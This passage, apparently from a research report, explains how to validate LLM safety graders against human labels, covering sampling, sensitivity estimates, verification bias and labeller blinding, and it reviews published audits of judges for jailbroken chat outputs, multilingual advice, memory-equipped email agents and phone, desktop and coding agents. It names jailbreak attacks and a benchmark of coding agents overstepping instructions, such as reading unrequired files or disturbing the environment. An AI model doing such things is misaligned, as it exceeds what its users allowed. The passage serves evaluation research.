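
The evaluator first decides which outputs the conclusion will cover. "How often does this model give harmful answers?" could refer to all 10,000 answers in a test run, only the answers to harmful requests, or next month's conversations with real users. A random sample from the test run supports a conclusion about the test run. To extend that conclusion to next month's users, the evaluator needs a separate argument that their conversations will be similar to those in the test run.

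The population includes outputs that the grader fails to grade. In *SciIntBench*, the test of research integrity described earlier, one judge returned no valid verdict for about 4.5% of 21,600 responses. Its high agreement with people was measured only on the audited responses it did grade. If a judge tends to fail on the strangest or most harmful material, its agreement with people on the rest will overstate its reliability. An audit can avoid this by labelling the ungraded outputs as a separate group.

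The next step is to divide the population into groups across which the grader's errors are likely to differ. An inventory of the training data can help in choosing these groups, for example by evaluated model, language, format or subject. *SciIntBench* drew 200 responses for each of its five ways of framing a prompt, and Mishra and colleagues drew 150 from each model. Equal numbers give a usable estimate for each group, but they distort the overall estimate when the groups differ in size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which is to weight each group's accuracy by its share of the population.

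Suppose 90% of the outputs are in English and 10% in Thai, and the evaluator labels 200 of each. If the grader correctly grades 96% of the English sample and 70% of the Thai sample, the plain average is 83%, but its accuracy over the whole population, with each language weighted by its share, is about 93%. The evaluator should also report the 70%, because the weighted figure barely reflects the grader's lower accuracy on Thai.

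Within each group, the evaluator has to choose outputs at random, which keeps the estimate reliable even when the grader makes mistakes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this by making all the judges fail together on about 8% of the items. The method's error guarantee still held because it depends on the random human audits. The quality of the judges affected only the number of human labels needed. The method also lets an evaluator look at the results as labels arrive and stop early, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

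Kim recommends labelling more outputs in groups where the grader predicts human labels poorly. In an example with two groups of 500 outputs, the best allocation requires 94 labels, 33 from the group where the grader does well and 61 from the other. A poor allocation requires 195 to estimate the overall average with the same precision. But Kim's formula gives about 101 if the evaluator samples both groups at the same rate, so an evaluator who doesn't yet know where the grader does poorly needs few extra labels when sampling evenly.

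### How many harmful outputs an audit needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of harmful outputs in the sample, because harmless ones carry no information about missed harm. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give a formula that medical researchers use for diagnostic tests:

sample size = z² × S × (1 − S) / (L² × prevalence)

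Here S is the sensitivity the evaluator expects, L is the acceptable error on either side, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Without the prevalence, the formula gives the number of harmful outputs needed. To measure a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 points, that is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a random sample needs about 6,900 outputs to include that many. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person 230 hours. Measuring specificity takes far fewer outputs, since nearly every output is harmless. About 141 random outputs would be enough to measure a specificity near 90% with the same precision.

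These numbers apply to each group separately, and an average prevalence can mislead the planner. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a clinical trial, assumed that each infection would be present in 10% of patients on average, for which the formula gives 1,383 participants. Some infections would be rarer, so the trial plan included adding stored and artificial specimens. Safety evaluations have the same difficulty. In the collection from Mishra and colleagues, the judge marked 1.5% of one model's responses as harmful and 6.2% of another's. Finding 138 harmful responses would take about 2,200 random responses from the second model and 9,200 from the first, more than the collection contains. Adding harmful examples from a public benchmark would make up the shortfall but reintroduce the mismatch that the audit is supposed to measure.

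### Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately

An evaluator may need fewer labels if the grader's verdicts are used to choose which outputs people label. In this method, called two-phase sampling, the grader first checks every output, and people then label a random sample of the flagged outputs and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If the grader flags 200 of 10,000 outputs, for example, people label one random sample from those 200 and another from the remaining 9,800.

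| | Outputs | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| Unflagged | 9,800 | 300 | 3 | 98 |

The 60 harmful outputs among 100 flagged ones scale up to 120 among 200. The 3 among 300 unflagged ones scale up to 98 among 9,800. Estimated sensitivity is therefore 120 / (120 + 98), or about 55%.

The 55% estimate is very uncertain. Finding 3 harmful outputs in 300 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9% for the true share of harmful outputs among those the grader did not flag. The grader may therefore have missed between 20 and 283 harmful outputs, which puts its sensitivity between roughly 30% and 85%. This range accounts only for uncertainty from the unflagged sample and treats the figure of 120 as exact. Changing a single label would also shift the estimate considerably, to 65% with 2 harmful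 outputs among the 300 or 48% with 4.

If the labellers had found no harmful outputs among the 300, the estimated sensitivity would have been 100%. But the true share of harmful outputs could have been about 1%, which again gives a sensitivity of 55%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied this problem in legal document searches, where lawyers need to know what share of the relevant documents a search has found. He points out that people who evaluate their own system without reporting the uncertainty have a perverse incentive to label fewer documents, since a smaller sample is less likely to include a miss.

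The estimate also tends to be too high in small samples. In one of Webber's scenarios, with 100 labels from each side, the true sensitivity is 25% and the average estimate is 31%. Ordinary symmetric confidence intervals also work badly. For one entry in a 2009 document-search competition, the upper limit was 107%. Webber recommends using a simulation to calculate the interval. Given what the labellers found, the evaluator draws many plausible totals of harmful outputs for the flagged and unflagged sides, computes the sensitivity for each pair of totals, and reports the middle 95% of the results. (The totals come from a beta-binomial distribution with both prior parameters set to 0.5.) For the example above, this gives a range of roughly 30% to 80%.

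Webber found that giving about 20% of the labels to flagged items and 80% to unflagged ones keeps the interval reasonably narrow in most cases, although it leaves fewer labels for estimating precision. The example is already close to that split, so the main way to narrow its range is to label more outputs. If people labelled 3,000 unflagged outputs and found 30 harmful ones, the range would shrink to about 46% to 64%, but the reading would take 100 hours.

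Subdividing the unflagged outputs can also help. Suppose 800 of them score just below the grader's cutoff, and these contain 80 of the 98 missed harmful outputs. Labelling 150 of the 800 and 150 of the other 9,000 would reduce the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 55 to 37, without any extra labels. The lower-scoring 9,000 still need a good share of the labels, because a grader with a coverage gap may score the harmful outputs it misses far below the cutoff.

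### What labelling only the flagged outputs leaves out

Labelling only the outputs that the grader flagged gives an estimate of its precision, but doesn't show how much of the harm it caught. In the example, the evaluator would learn that 60% of the flagged outputs were harmful, but not whether the grader had caught every harmful output or only a tenth of them. At least one audit of safety graders labelled only flagged outputs, which is where most of the harm turns up.

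Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences who receives the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people with biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity 58%. Scaling up the biopsy results to all 100 abnormal and 400 normal scans, as in the two-phase example, gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%.

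Scaling up is only valid if, among outputs with the same verdict, the labelled ones resemble the unlabelled ones. A reviewer who browses the unflagged outputs and labels the suspicious ones breaks that condition. If the evaluator instead chooses outputs at random and records the sampling rates, the condition holds by design. Readers of an audit need those rates too. Mishra and colleagues describe their audit sample as 150 responses from each model, and their judge marked 163 of the 1,050 as harmful. At the collection's overall rate of 3.66%, a random sample would have contained about 38. Harmful responses must have been far more common in the audit sample, so the sample's agreement figures don't carry over directly to the collection.

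Flagged and unflagged outputs also need labels of the same quality. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. An evaluator would make this mistake by sending flagged outputs to chemists and unflagged ones to crowdworkers, who might miss the same dangerous instructions the grader missed.

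### Hiding the grader's verdict from the labellers

Asking people to check the grader's verdicts, instead of labelling the outputs unaided, can make the grader look more accurate than it is. In an experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers tagged themes in quotations from community discussions, some unaided and others with tags suggested by a language model. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when judged against the majority labels of the unaided workers, and 0.79 when judged against workers who had seen its suggestions.

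The suggestions didn't save time either, although the assisted workers had an extra question to answer. Checking agreement between the labellers would not have exposed the problem. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers endorsed rose from 8% without suggestions to as much as 38% with them, so the labels influenced by the suggestions looked more reliable. Theme tagging is more subjective than most safety labelling, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts may be harder to sway, but hiding the grader's verdict takes almost no effort. The evaluator should also remove the grader's score and explanation, and shuffle flagged and unflagged outputs together, because a labeller who receives a batch of flagged outputs already knows the verdict.

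### How reliable the human labels are

If two people label each output independently, the evaluator can measure how far they agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, the two labellers agreed on 92.6% of responses, with a kappa of 0.66. One marked 161 responses as harmful and the other 103. The published figures imply that both marked the same 93 as harmful, so they agreed on only 54% of the 171 responses that at least one of them considered harmful. The same figures can be used to calculate how well the judge does against each labeller.

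| Person used as the standard | Marked harmful | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller | 161 | 86% | 85% |
| Second labeller | 103 | 91% | 58% |

Between 15% and 42% of the judge's flags in this sample are false alarms, depending on whose labels count as correct. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people well enough to label the whole collection. That seems fair for their main purpose of showing that harmful prompts often get harmless answers, but an absolute rate of harm calculated from the judge's labels deserves less trust.

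Kappa can also be low when labellers and graders mostly agree, if nearly all the outputs belong to one class. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots as mental health counsellors, had annotators label responses without seeing the grader's predictions. The grader agreed with one annotator 86.8% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.33. The published figures are consistent with a sample in which that annotator judged 82 of 91 responses harmful, and the grader correctly passed 4 of the other 9. Nine harmless responses are far too few to measure specificity, though it is discouraging that the grader misjudged five of them.

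Agreement also depends on how hard the sample is. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, individual annotators matched the dataset's labels for 88.1% of the original queries but only 72.6% of the responses, which its developers wrote to fall near a policy boundary. The annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.55 on borderline prompts that another grader had misjudged. Replacing an existing dataset's labels with the new ones slightly improved the classifiers trained on it, raising their average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, so these agreement figures don't imply careless labelling.

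Difficulty can also change with the evaluated model. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared human harm ratings across eight model releases and found that people agreed more about some models' responses than about others', apparently because some responses were ambiguous. An evaluator who measures human agreement only once, on an old model, may later blame the grader for disagreements that people would also have with each other.

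### Treating disagreement as information

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that evaluators can still judge a grader by human labels when labellers disagree, by modelling the disagreement. The paper distinguishes real differences of opinion from lapses of attention, and both from the effect of making people choose one answer when they consider more than one reasonable.

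Forcing labellers to choose between two labels can have a large effect on the results. Suppose 30% of labellers think an output is clearly harmful, 30% think it is clearly harmless, and 40% could accept either label. If everyone in the middle group chooses "harmless", 30% of the labels will be "harmful". If they all choose "harmful", 70% will be. The majority label changes even though nobody's opinion of the output has. A grader that decides such cases differently from people will appear to make errors, and one that happens to decide them the same way will appear better than it is.

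Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend letting labellers select every answer they find reasonable. They tested the idea with five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments. The model that ranked best under the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

This is a good answer to the objection that people disagree, but it leaves two problems. Someone still has to decide how many people must find an output harmful before it counts as harmful, which Guerdan and colleagues treat as a question of policy. And no model of disagreement can detect an error that all the labellers share. If none of them knows enough chemistry to recognise a working synthesis route, they will all give it the same wrong label.

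### A regression on grader and evaluated model

Once the labels are in, the evaluator can compute sensitivity and specificity for each group. With many groups and few labels, a regression can show which differences are larger than chance would produce. Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, propose a framework in which people and automated graders score the same outputs, and a statistical model explains each score:

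φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(evaluated model) + β₃(grader, evaluated model)

The method converts φ, a position on a continuous scale, into the probability of each possible score. The first term, β₀, is a baseline. The second shows whether a grader is generally harsher or more lenient than the others, and the third shows whether one evaluated model generally gets higher scores. The last term, the interaction, shows whether a grader treats a particular model's outputs differently.

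For graders used off-distribution, the interaction matters most. Suppose people mark 10% of both an old and a new model's outputs as harmful, while the grader marks 10% of the old model's and 5% of the new one's. Anyone relying on the grader would conclude that the new model was safer, because the grader is lenient only towards that model. If it were equally lenient towards both, it would still rank them correctly. A regression without the interaction term would spread the grader's leniency over both models.

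The estimates have uncertainty ranges, and estimating interactions usually takes more data than estimating overall differences. In one example, Dubois and colleagues check whether graders favour models from their own family. The ranges partly overlap, and they acknowledge that a firm conclusion would need more data. All their examples use simulated data, as do those in the later conference version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The examples show how to read the results when a bias is present, but not how large such biases are in real evaluations.

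The basic version also compares average scores, so missed harm and false alarms can cancel out and hide the interaction, as they can in a reported rate. An evaluator can avoid this by fitting the grader's verdicts separately for the outputs that people labelled harmful and those they labelled harmless. The interaction is then a difference in sensitivity for the harmful outputs and in specificity for the harmless ones.

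### RAND's comparison with expert graders

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared automated grades with human grades on four datasets. It tested five ways of instructing a judge, using five language models from OpenAI and Anthropic as judges. The simplest was a single prompt with the task, the scoring scale and a description of each score. The others included having a model rewrite the rubric, splitting the rubric into smaller criteria, and optimising the prompt automatically on synthetic examples.

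They measured the average distance between the judge's grade and the human grade, as a fraction of the scale. The table shows this error for GPT-4.1 with the single prompt, next to the available comparisons.

| Dataset | GPT-4.1, single prompt | Baseline grader | Non-expert people |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.286 | 0.159 |
| HarmBench responses | 0.098 | 0.346 | |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | | 0.187 |
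| Logs of agents ordering DNA | 0.038 | 0.129 | |

The report's headline figure, 9 to 25 percentage points, is the reduction in error compared with the baseline graders. This judge's errors ranged from about 4% to 13% of the scale. Its advantage over non-experts is less certain, because only three people graded each of the two datasets used for that comparison, and the difference on the biology answers was not statistically significant after allowing for differences between individual graders.

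The elaborate methods often did worse. When a model rewrote the rubric for HarmBench, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.436. Automatic optimisation raised it to 0.469, probably because the prompt overfitted the synthetic examples. The judge and the responses were the same in each case, so a change of instructions alone can make an earlier validation unreliable.

Dev and colleagues warn that human graders make mistakes too, and that wrong or ambiguous labels may prevent these datasets from showing further improvement. They advise developers to check a grader against experts in the relevant field before using it. An audit where harm is rare would need a different error measure from theirs, which, like raw agreement, would give a nearly perfect score to a grader that marks everything harmless.

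## Comparing the grader with people across models, attacks, subjects, languages and formats

An audit measures one grader on one set of outputs, and few evaluators can repeat it for every new model, language and task. Published comparisons between graders and people are the next best guide. They don't give the error rates for a new evaluation, but they suggest which outputs to label first, and these aren't always the ones that look least like the grader's training data.

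### Four safety graders and 6,642 human labels

The most discouraging comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), concludes that graders do little better than chance on the outputs of models under attack. The study tested four open models on 100 requests drawn at random from the 400 in HarmBench's test set. The models were Google's Gemma 3 1B and 27B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The researchers sent the requests directly and through four attacks: GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR.

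The StrongREJECT grader, fine-tuned for an earlier benchmark, then scored every output for harmfulness from 0 to 1. People labelled only outputs that scored above 0.5, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget. Most attempts end in a refusal or irrelevant text, and Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts at a single request.

The labellers saw the original request and the output, and rated the output from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful, so partial answers with heavy caveats were included. As in HarmBench, instructions didn't have to work to count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs, and paid labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the paid assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts. With the sample's mix of labels, that would be a kappa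 of about 0.85, so careless labelling probably doesn't explain the main result.

StrongREJECT had flagged all 6,642 outputs in this sample, but people judged only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful, so nearly four in five of the flags were false alarms. The paper prints 78% beside the harmful count and 22% beside the harmless count, but it must have swapped them. It also reports that the number of outputs falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5, so the top three ratings can hold at most 60% of the sample, not 78%.

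The researchers next ran four other graders on the labelled outputs: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. For the main comparison, they used a subset of 2,746 outputs in which half the outputs from each combination of model and attack were harmful. A grader that guesses is right 50% of the time on this subset, and Youden's J equals twice the accuracy, minus one.

The paper reports an average accuracy of 57% in one passage and 53% in another, which gives a J of 0.14 or 0.06. With a J of 0.14, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two models would appear as 1.4 points. Results varied with the model and the attack. On directly prompted requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly graded 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of the larger Gemma's. Smaller models' outputs were generally slightly harder to grade.

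These finer differences are less reliable than the average. Each of the subset's 20 combinations of model and attack contains about 137 outputs, so its measured accuracy is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction. The gap between 45% and 58% is only just larger than chance would usually produce, and it is one of many gaps that the researchers could have picked out. It is therefore weak evidence that HarmBench's classifier works well on Gemma's outputs but not on Llama's.

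Changing the cutoff would not make the graders reliable. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE attacks to 0.64 under GCG attacks. Accuracy also differed between categories of harm and between individual requests, averaging 70% on the 41 requests that the graders handled best.

### Which outputs the coin-flip result describes

An accuracy near 50% applies to outputs that another grader had already misjudged or at least rated as possibly harmful. Suppose a test run has 10,000 outputs. In 9,000 of them the model plainly refuses, and every grader passes them. A first grader flags the other 1,000, of which 220 are harmful. A second grader that guesses at random on those 1,000 marks 110 of the harmful outputs and 390 of the harmless ones as harmful. Over the whole run, its accuracy is 95% and its specificity is 96%.

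The coin-flip result is consistent with the 93.2% agreement that *HarmBench* reports for its classifier, because the two figures describe different populations. But the second grader in the example would still report a harm rate of 5% when the true rate is 2.2%, and 78% of its flags would be false alarms. High overall accuracy means little when nearly all of it comes from refusals that a keyword search could recognise. Comparisons between attacks depend on the difficult outputs, and repeated sampling produces more of them.

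The way the researchers chose the outputs probably also made the graders look worse at ranking. Graders tend to rely on similar cues, such as the absence of a refusal. StrongREJECT had already removed nearly all outputs without those cues, so the cues no longer helped a second grader tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. Similarly, height predicts basketball skill less well among professionals than among the general public.

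Labellers never saw the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT scored at 0.5 or below, so the audit leaves out most missed harm, a problem known as verification bias. The audit can show how often the other four graders miss harm that StrongREJECT caught, but not how often they miss harm in general. One of them might be much better at detecting the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, but the audit would not show this.

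Different definitions of harm could account for some of the disagreement. The labellers' scale counts a heavily hedged answer as harmful, while HarmBench's classifier might reasonably treat it as too vague to count. But the researchers found no consistent relation between individual graders' scores and the five-point human ratings of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs. A stricter standard for what counts as harmful wouldn't explain this alone, because graders applying it would still score full compliance above explicit refusal.

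The graders were also old by the time the audit appeared. All four date from 2024, and HarmBench's classifier is built on Llama 2, a model from 2023. None is a recent general model with written instructions, which many evaluators now use. The researchers expect later graders to fail in the same ways, but the audit contains no direct evidence for that. They also left out outputs from commercial models, partly because sending those models harmful requests led to account suspensions. They tested no special defences, some of which train a model to respond to unsafe requests with garbled text that could be even harder to grade.

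ReliableBench, one of two datasets produced by the audit, consists of the 41 requests with the highest grader accuracy. The 70% accuracy on those requests is probably an overestimate, because the researchers selected them using the same labels they then used to measure accuracy. An evaluator who switches to ReliableBench would also test a narrower range of requests, and could miss dangerous responses to the ones left out.

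JudgeStressTest contains 971 outputs on which at most one of the four graders matched the human label. If four graders were each right 55% of the time and erred independently, about 24% of the balanced subset, or some 660 outputs, would meet this criterion by chance. The actual errors overlap more than that. A grader's accuracy fell to between 34% and 45% when exactly one of the other three was right, and one grader's fell to 17% when the other three were all wrong. These outputs may be hard for any grader of this type, but wrong human labels would produce the same pattern. Anyone planning to train on this set should have it relabelled first.

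### Advice, violence and five translations

The audit covered English answers to openly harmful requests. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) studied requests whose harm is harder to recognise. They collected 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields, such as estimating a credit score or deciding whom to hire, and compared them with 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini answered all of them, and the researchers used Google Translate to translate the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

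Six prompted judges from five developers then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe, whether it refused, and whether it gave enough warnings. No people labelled the responses, so the study can't show which judge is right. But when judges disagree on a question, some of them must be wrong by any single standard.

The table shows how much the six judges agreed on whether a response was safe. The first figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two judges. It uses the same scale, and negative values mean agreement was worse than chance. The percentages are raw agreement.

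| Language | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| French | −0.02 (77%) | 0.61 (90%) |
| Arabic | −0.01 (79%) | 0.60 (91%) |
| Farsi | −0.02 (77%) | 0.56 (91%) |
| Hindi | −0.03 (75%) | 0.48 (90%) |
| Telugu | −0.04 (78%) | 0.42 (90%) |

On regulated advice, the judges agreed no better than chance in any language, including English. (The published advice results give identical figures for French and Farsi on all six questions, so one row is probably a copying error.) On overt harm, agreement was fair in English and about a third lower in Telugu. A test that measured only the drop from English to Telugu would have missed the larger problem, the poor agreement on advice that was already present in English.

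Some of the disagreement is about policy. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly passed it. The study instructed the judges only to decide whether the response was safe, so each had to supply its own definition. An evaluator can reduce such disagreement by specifying in writing whether unlicensed advice counts as harm.

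GPT-4o mini, which had written the responses, gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict in all six languages. This consistency is worthless because a judge that always gives the same verdict can't tell safe advice from unsafe. Haiku's verdicts matched across languages only 80% of the time, but they did differ between responses.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that the judge was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out. The evaluated model often answered a question about a credit score or a visa with a single confident sentence and no disclaimer. In one case the judge labelled the Hindi version unsafe for lacking a warning but passed the English original, which lacked the same warning. Advice may be so much harder to grade than violence because a judge can find dangerous instructions in the text but will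 detect a missing caveat only if it checks for one.

They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite each English piece of advice in ten styles, for example more formal, shorter or more hesitant. Gemini's safety verdicts matched across these versions 78% of the time, compared with 87% across the six languages, so changing the style affected its verdicts more than translation did. Not all of this disagreement is error, because one rewrite made the endorsement stronger and another made it more cautious, and cautious financial advice may be safer.

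When few outputs are risky, a judge can also agree with human labels fairly often and still get the risky ones wrong. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a pilot in which a small prompted judge matched the human safety label on 72% of 54 outputs. Always giving the most common label would have matched 80%. The judge matched the label on none of the 11 outputs labelled as risky, even though its instructions included the expected behaviour for each item. One person wrote the items and labelled the outputs, and the judge graded some of its own answers, so the pilot is useful only as an example of how agreement figures can mislead.

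### Agents that remember earlier work

An agent's record is harder to grade than a chat reply because whether an action is harmful often depends on what came before it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied office assistants that answer email and store notes from earlier tasks. Such an assistant might, for example, put a patient's details into a reply to somebody else. To measure how much memory contributes to such risks, the researchers had the same model answer each email with and without its stored notes, and a prompted judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) graded both replies. A person then checked 855 such pairs.

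| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies according to the person | 83 | 177 |
| Unsafe replies according to the judge | 114 | 287 |
| Unsafe replies the judge missed | 4 | 2 |
| Safe replies the judge marked unsafe | 35 | 112 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| Specificity | 95% | 83% |

The judge missed almost no unsafe replies in either condition, but its false alarms more than tripled when the assistant had a memory. Memory raised the share of replies labelled unsafe by 11 percentage points in the person's labels and by 20 in the judge's. A grader whose error rates stay the same understates the difference between two conditions, but here the error rates changed with the condition, and the judge overstated the difference.

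Al-Tawaha and colleagues acknowledge that their judge overstates the rate of unsafe replies, and call their results an upper bound. Their main claim is that the danger grows as memory accumulates. They argue that the judge's mistakes can't create a false trend because they come from its reasoning and don't depend on how much the assistant has stored. That may be right, but false alarms jump between no memory and some memory, which is a reason to check the trend against human labels at several amounts of memory.

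The judge's reliability also depended on where the emails came from. For replies written with memory, the published figures imply a specificity of about 71% for a synthetic university registrar's office and 83% for a synthetic medical practice. For real emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, it was 99%, with two false alarms and no misses in 186 replies. The researchers attributed the difference to the judge flagging routine professional work in the synthetic offices. For example, when a student asked about his own graduation status and received his own record, the judge flagged the reply as a breach of confidentiality.

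The Enron result shows that a prompted judge can grade agents with memory very well. It is also the least typical of the three, because the Enron emails have been public for years and Al-Tawaha and colleagues think language models probably saw them in training. A company's private emails could be more like the registrar's.

### Records of agents using phones and computers

Safety classifiers built for chat did very badly on agent logs in the tests described earlier. Prompted judges do much better, at least on the simpler question of whether an agent did its job. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 records of agents using Android phones, covering tasks from six benchmarks and 59 apps. Two to four people labelled each record as a success or failure and settled disagreements by discussion. Before discussion, pairs of labellers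 agreed 88.4% of the time.

The researchers tested six ways of presenting a record to a judge, each with five language models. The 30 judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of the records. The most accurate judge, at 90.9%, was Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots from the record. It matched the final label about as often as two people agreed with each other, but this comparison slightly favors the judge because discussion had improved the final labels.

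Two models with similar accuracy could make opposite mistakes. Wang and colleagues looked at records that at least four of the five more elaborate methods had misjudged. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, there were 48 such records, and in 30 the judge marked a success as a failure, often because it relied on the last screenshot when the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78, and in 71 the judge marked a failure as a success, typically one where the agent had done only part of the task or had ignored a condition, such as finding the *nearest* car park. A company that switched judge models could therefore see its agents' measured success rate rise even if the agents hadn't changed.

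One judge in the study, WebJudge-7B, was plainly off-distribution, since its developers had fine-tuned it on records of agents using websites and the study tested it on records of agents using phones. It graded 76.3% of the phone-use records correctly, a lower share than any of the 30 prompted judges. GPT-5 mini reached 87.6% with the same grading procedure. GPT-5 mini is probably also the stronger model, so training on website records probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the result doesn't support the idea that a grader specialised in one kind of agent will transfer to another.

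The choice of phone judge, however, transferred well between benchmarks. The researchers picked the best of the 30 judges on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, repeating this so that each benchmark was left out once. On average, the chosen judge was only 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge on the benchmark left out. An evaluator who selects a judge for phone tasks using one set of apps therefore has a good chance of choosing well for another.

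A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to decide. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for coding agents that overstep their instructions while doing ordinary work. Three people labelled 200 runs on four criteria, and the researchers compared the majority labels with those of three prompted judges. The table gives raw agreement.

| Criterion | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
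|---|---|---|---|
| Read the required files and no others | 96.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Left the computing environment intact | 92.5% | 98.0% | 74.0% |
| Avoided wasting computing resources | 93.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| Did what the user asked | 72.0% | 68.5% | 70.5% |

No judge was best at everything. DeepSeek scored 48% on wasted resources, which is worse than always giving the more common answer, since that would score at least 50%. The high scores on wasted resources may also be misleading. Gemini later found wasted resources in fewer than a fifth of runs for all but one of the benchmark's combinations of agent, model and task. If the 200 labelled runs were similar, a judge could have scored 80% or more without detecting any wasted resources.

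All three judges did poorly at deciding whether the agent had done what the user asked. According to Do and colleagues, this requires following every action through a long log and working out the combined result, whereas a judge can often settle the other criteria by finding one decisive line.

Results on computer-use agents seem to contradict this at first. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) broke 305 long desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people label every step of an agent's record. Labelling took 5 to 20 hours per task, which helps explain why such comparisons are rare. For each step, the judge had to say which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. The table compares people with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, run with no explicit reasoning and with the maximum amount.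 The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the possible answers so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

| Question about each step | Judge, no reasoning | Judge, maximum reasoning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 94.5 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 67.5 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 69.5 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 67.8 | 94.3 | 97.6 |

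With maximum reasoning, the judge was almost as good as a person at recognising a completed subgoal, even in records with hundreds of steps. It worked through a list of small goals that people had checked beforehand, whereas the coding judges had to give one verdict on a whole task. It was also a newer model, which probably helped. Even so, the two results suggest that an evaluator with long records should divide the question into parts before looking for a better judge.

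The judge still had difficulty assessing feasibility, and more reasoning made it less accurate. People labelled the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while the judge did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning. Even if all of the 5.1% were correct, the judge would have identified only a third of the infeasible cases. The researchers suspect that feasibility is partly subjective, since a menu option can seem not to exist until somebody finds it. But people agreed with each other far more often than the judge agreed with them, so subjectivity can't fully explain the gap. This judge would be a poor choice for checking whether an agent admits that it can't do something, despite its excellent score on completion.

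### Expert judgement without a checklist

Some outputs are hard to grade because only experts can tell good from bad, and the experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher scored alone, discussed disagreements with a partner and then revised the scores.

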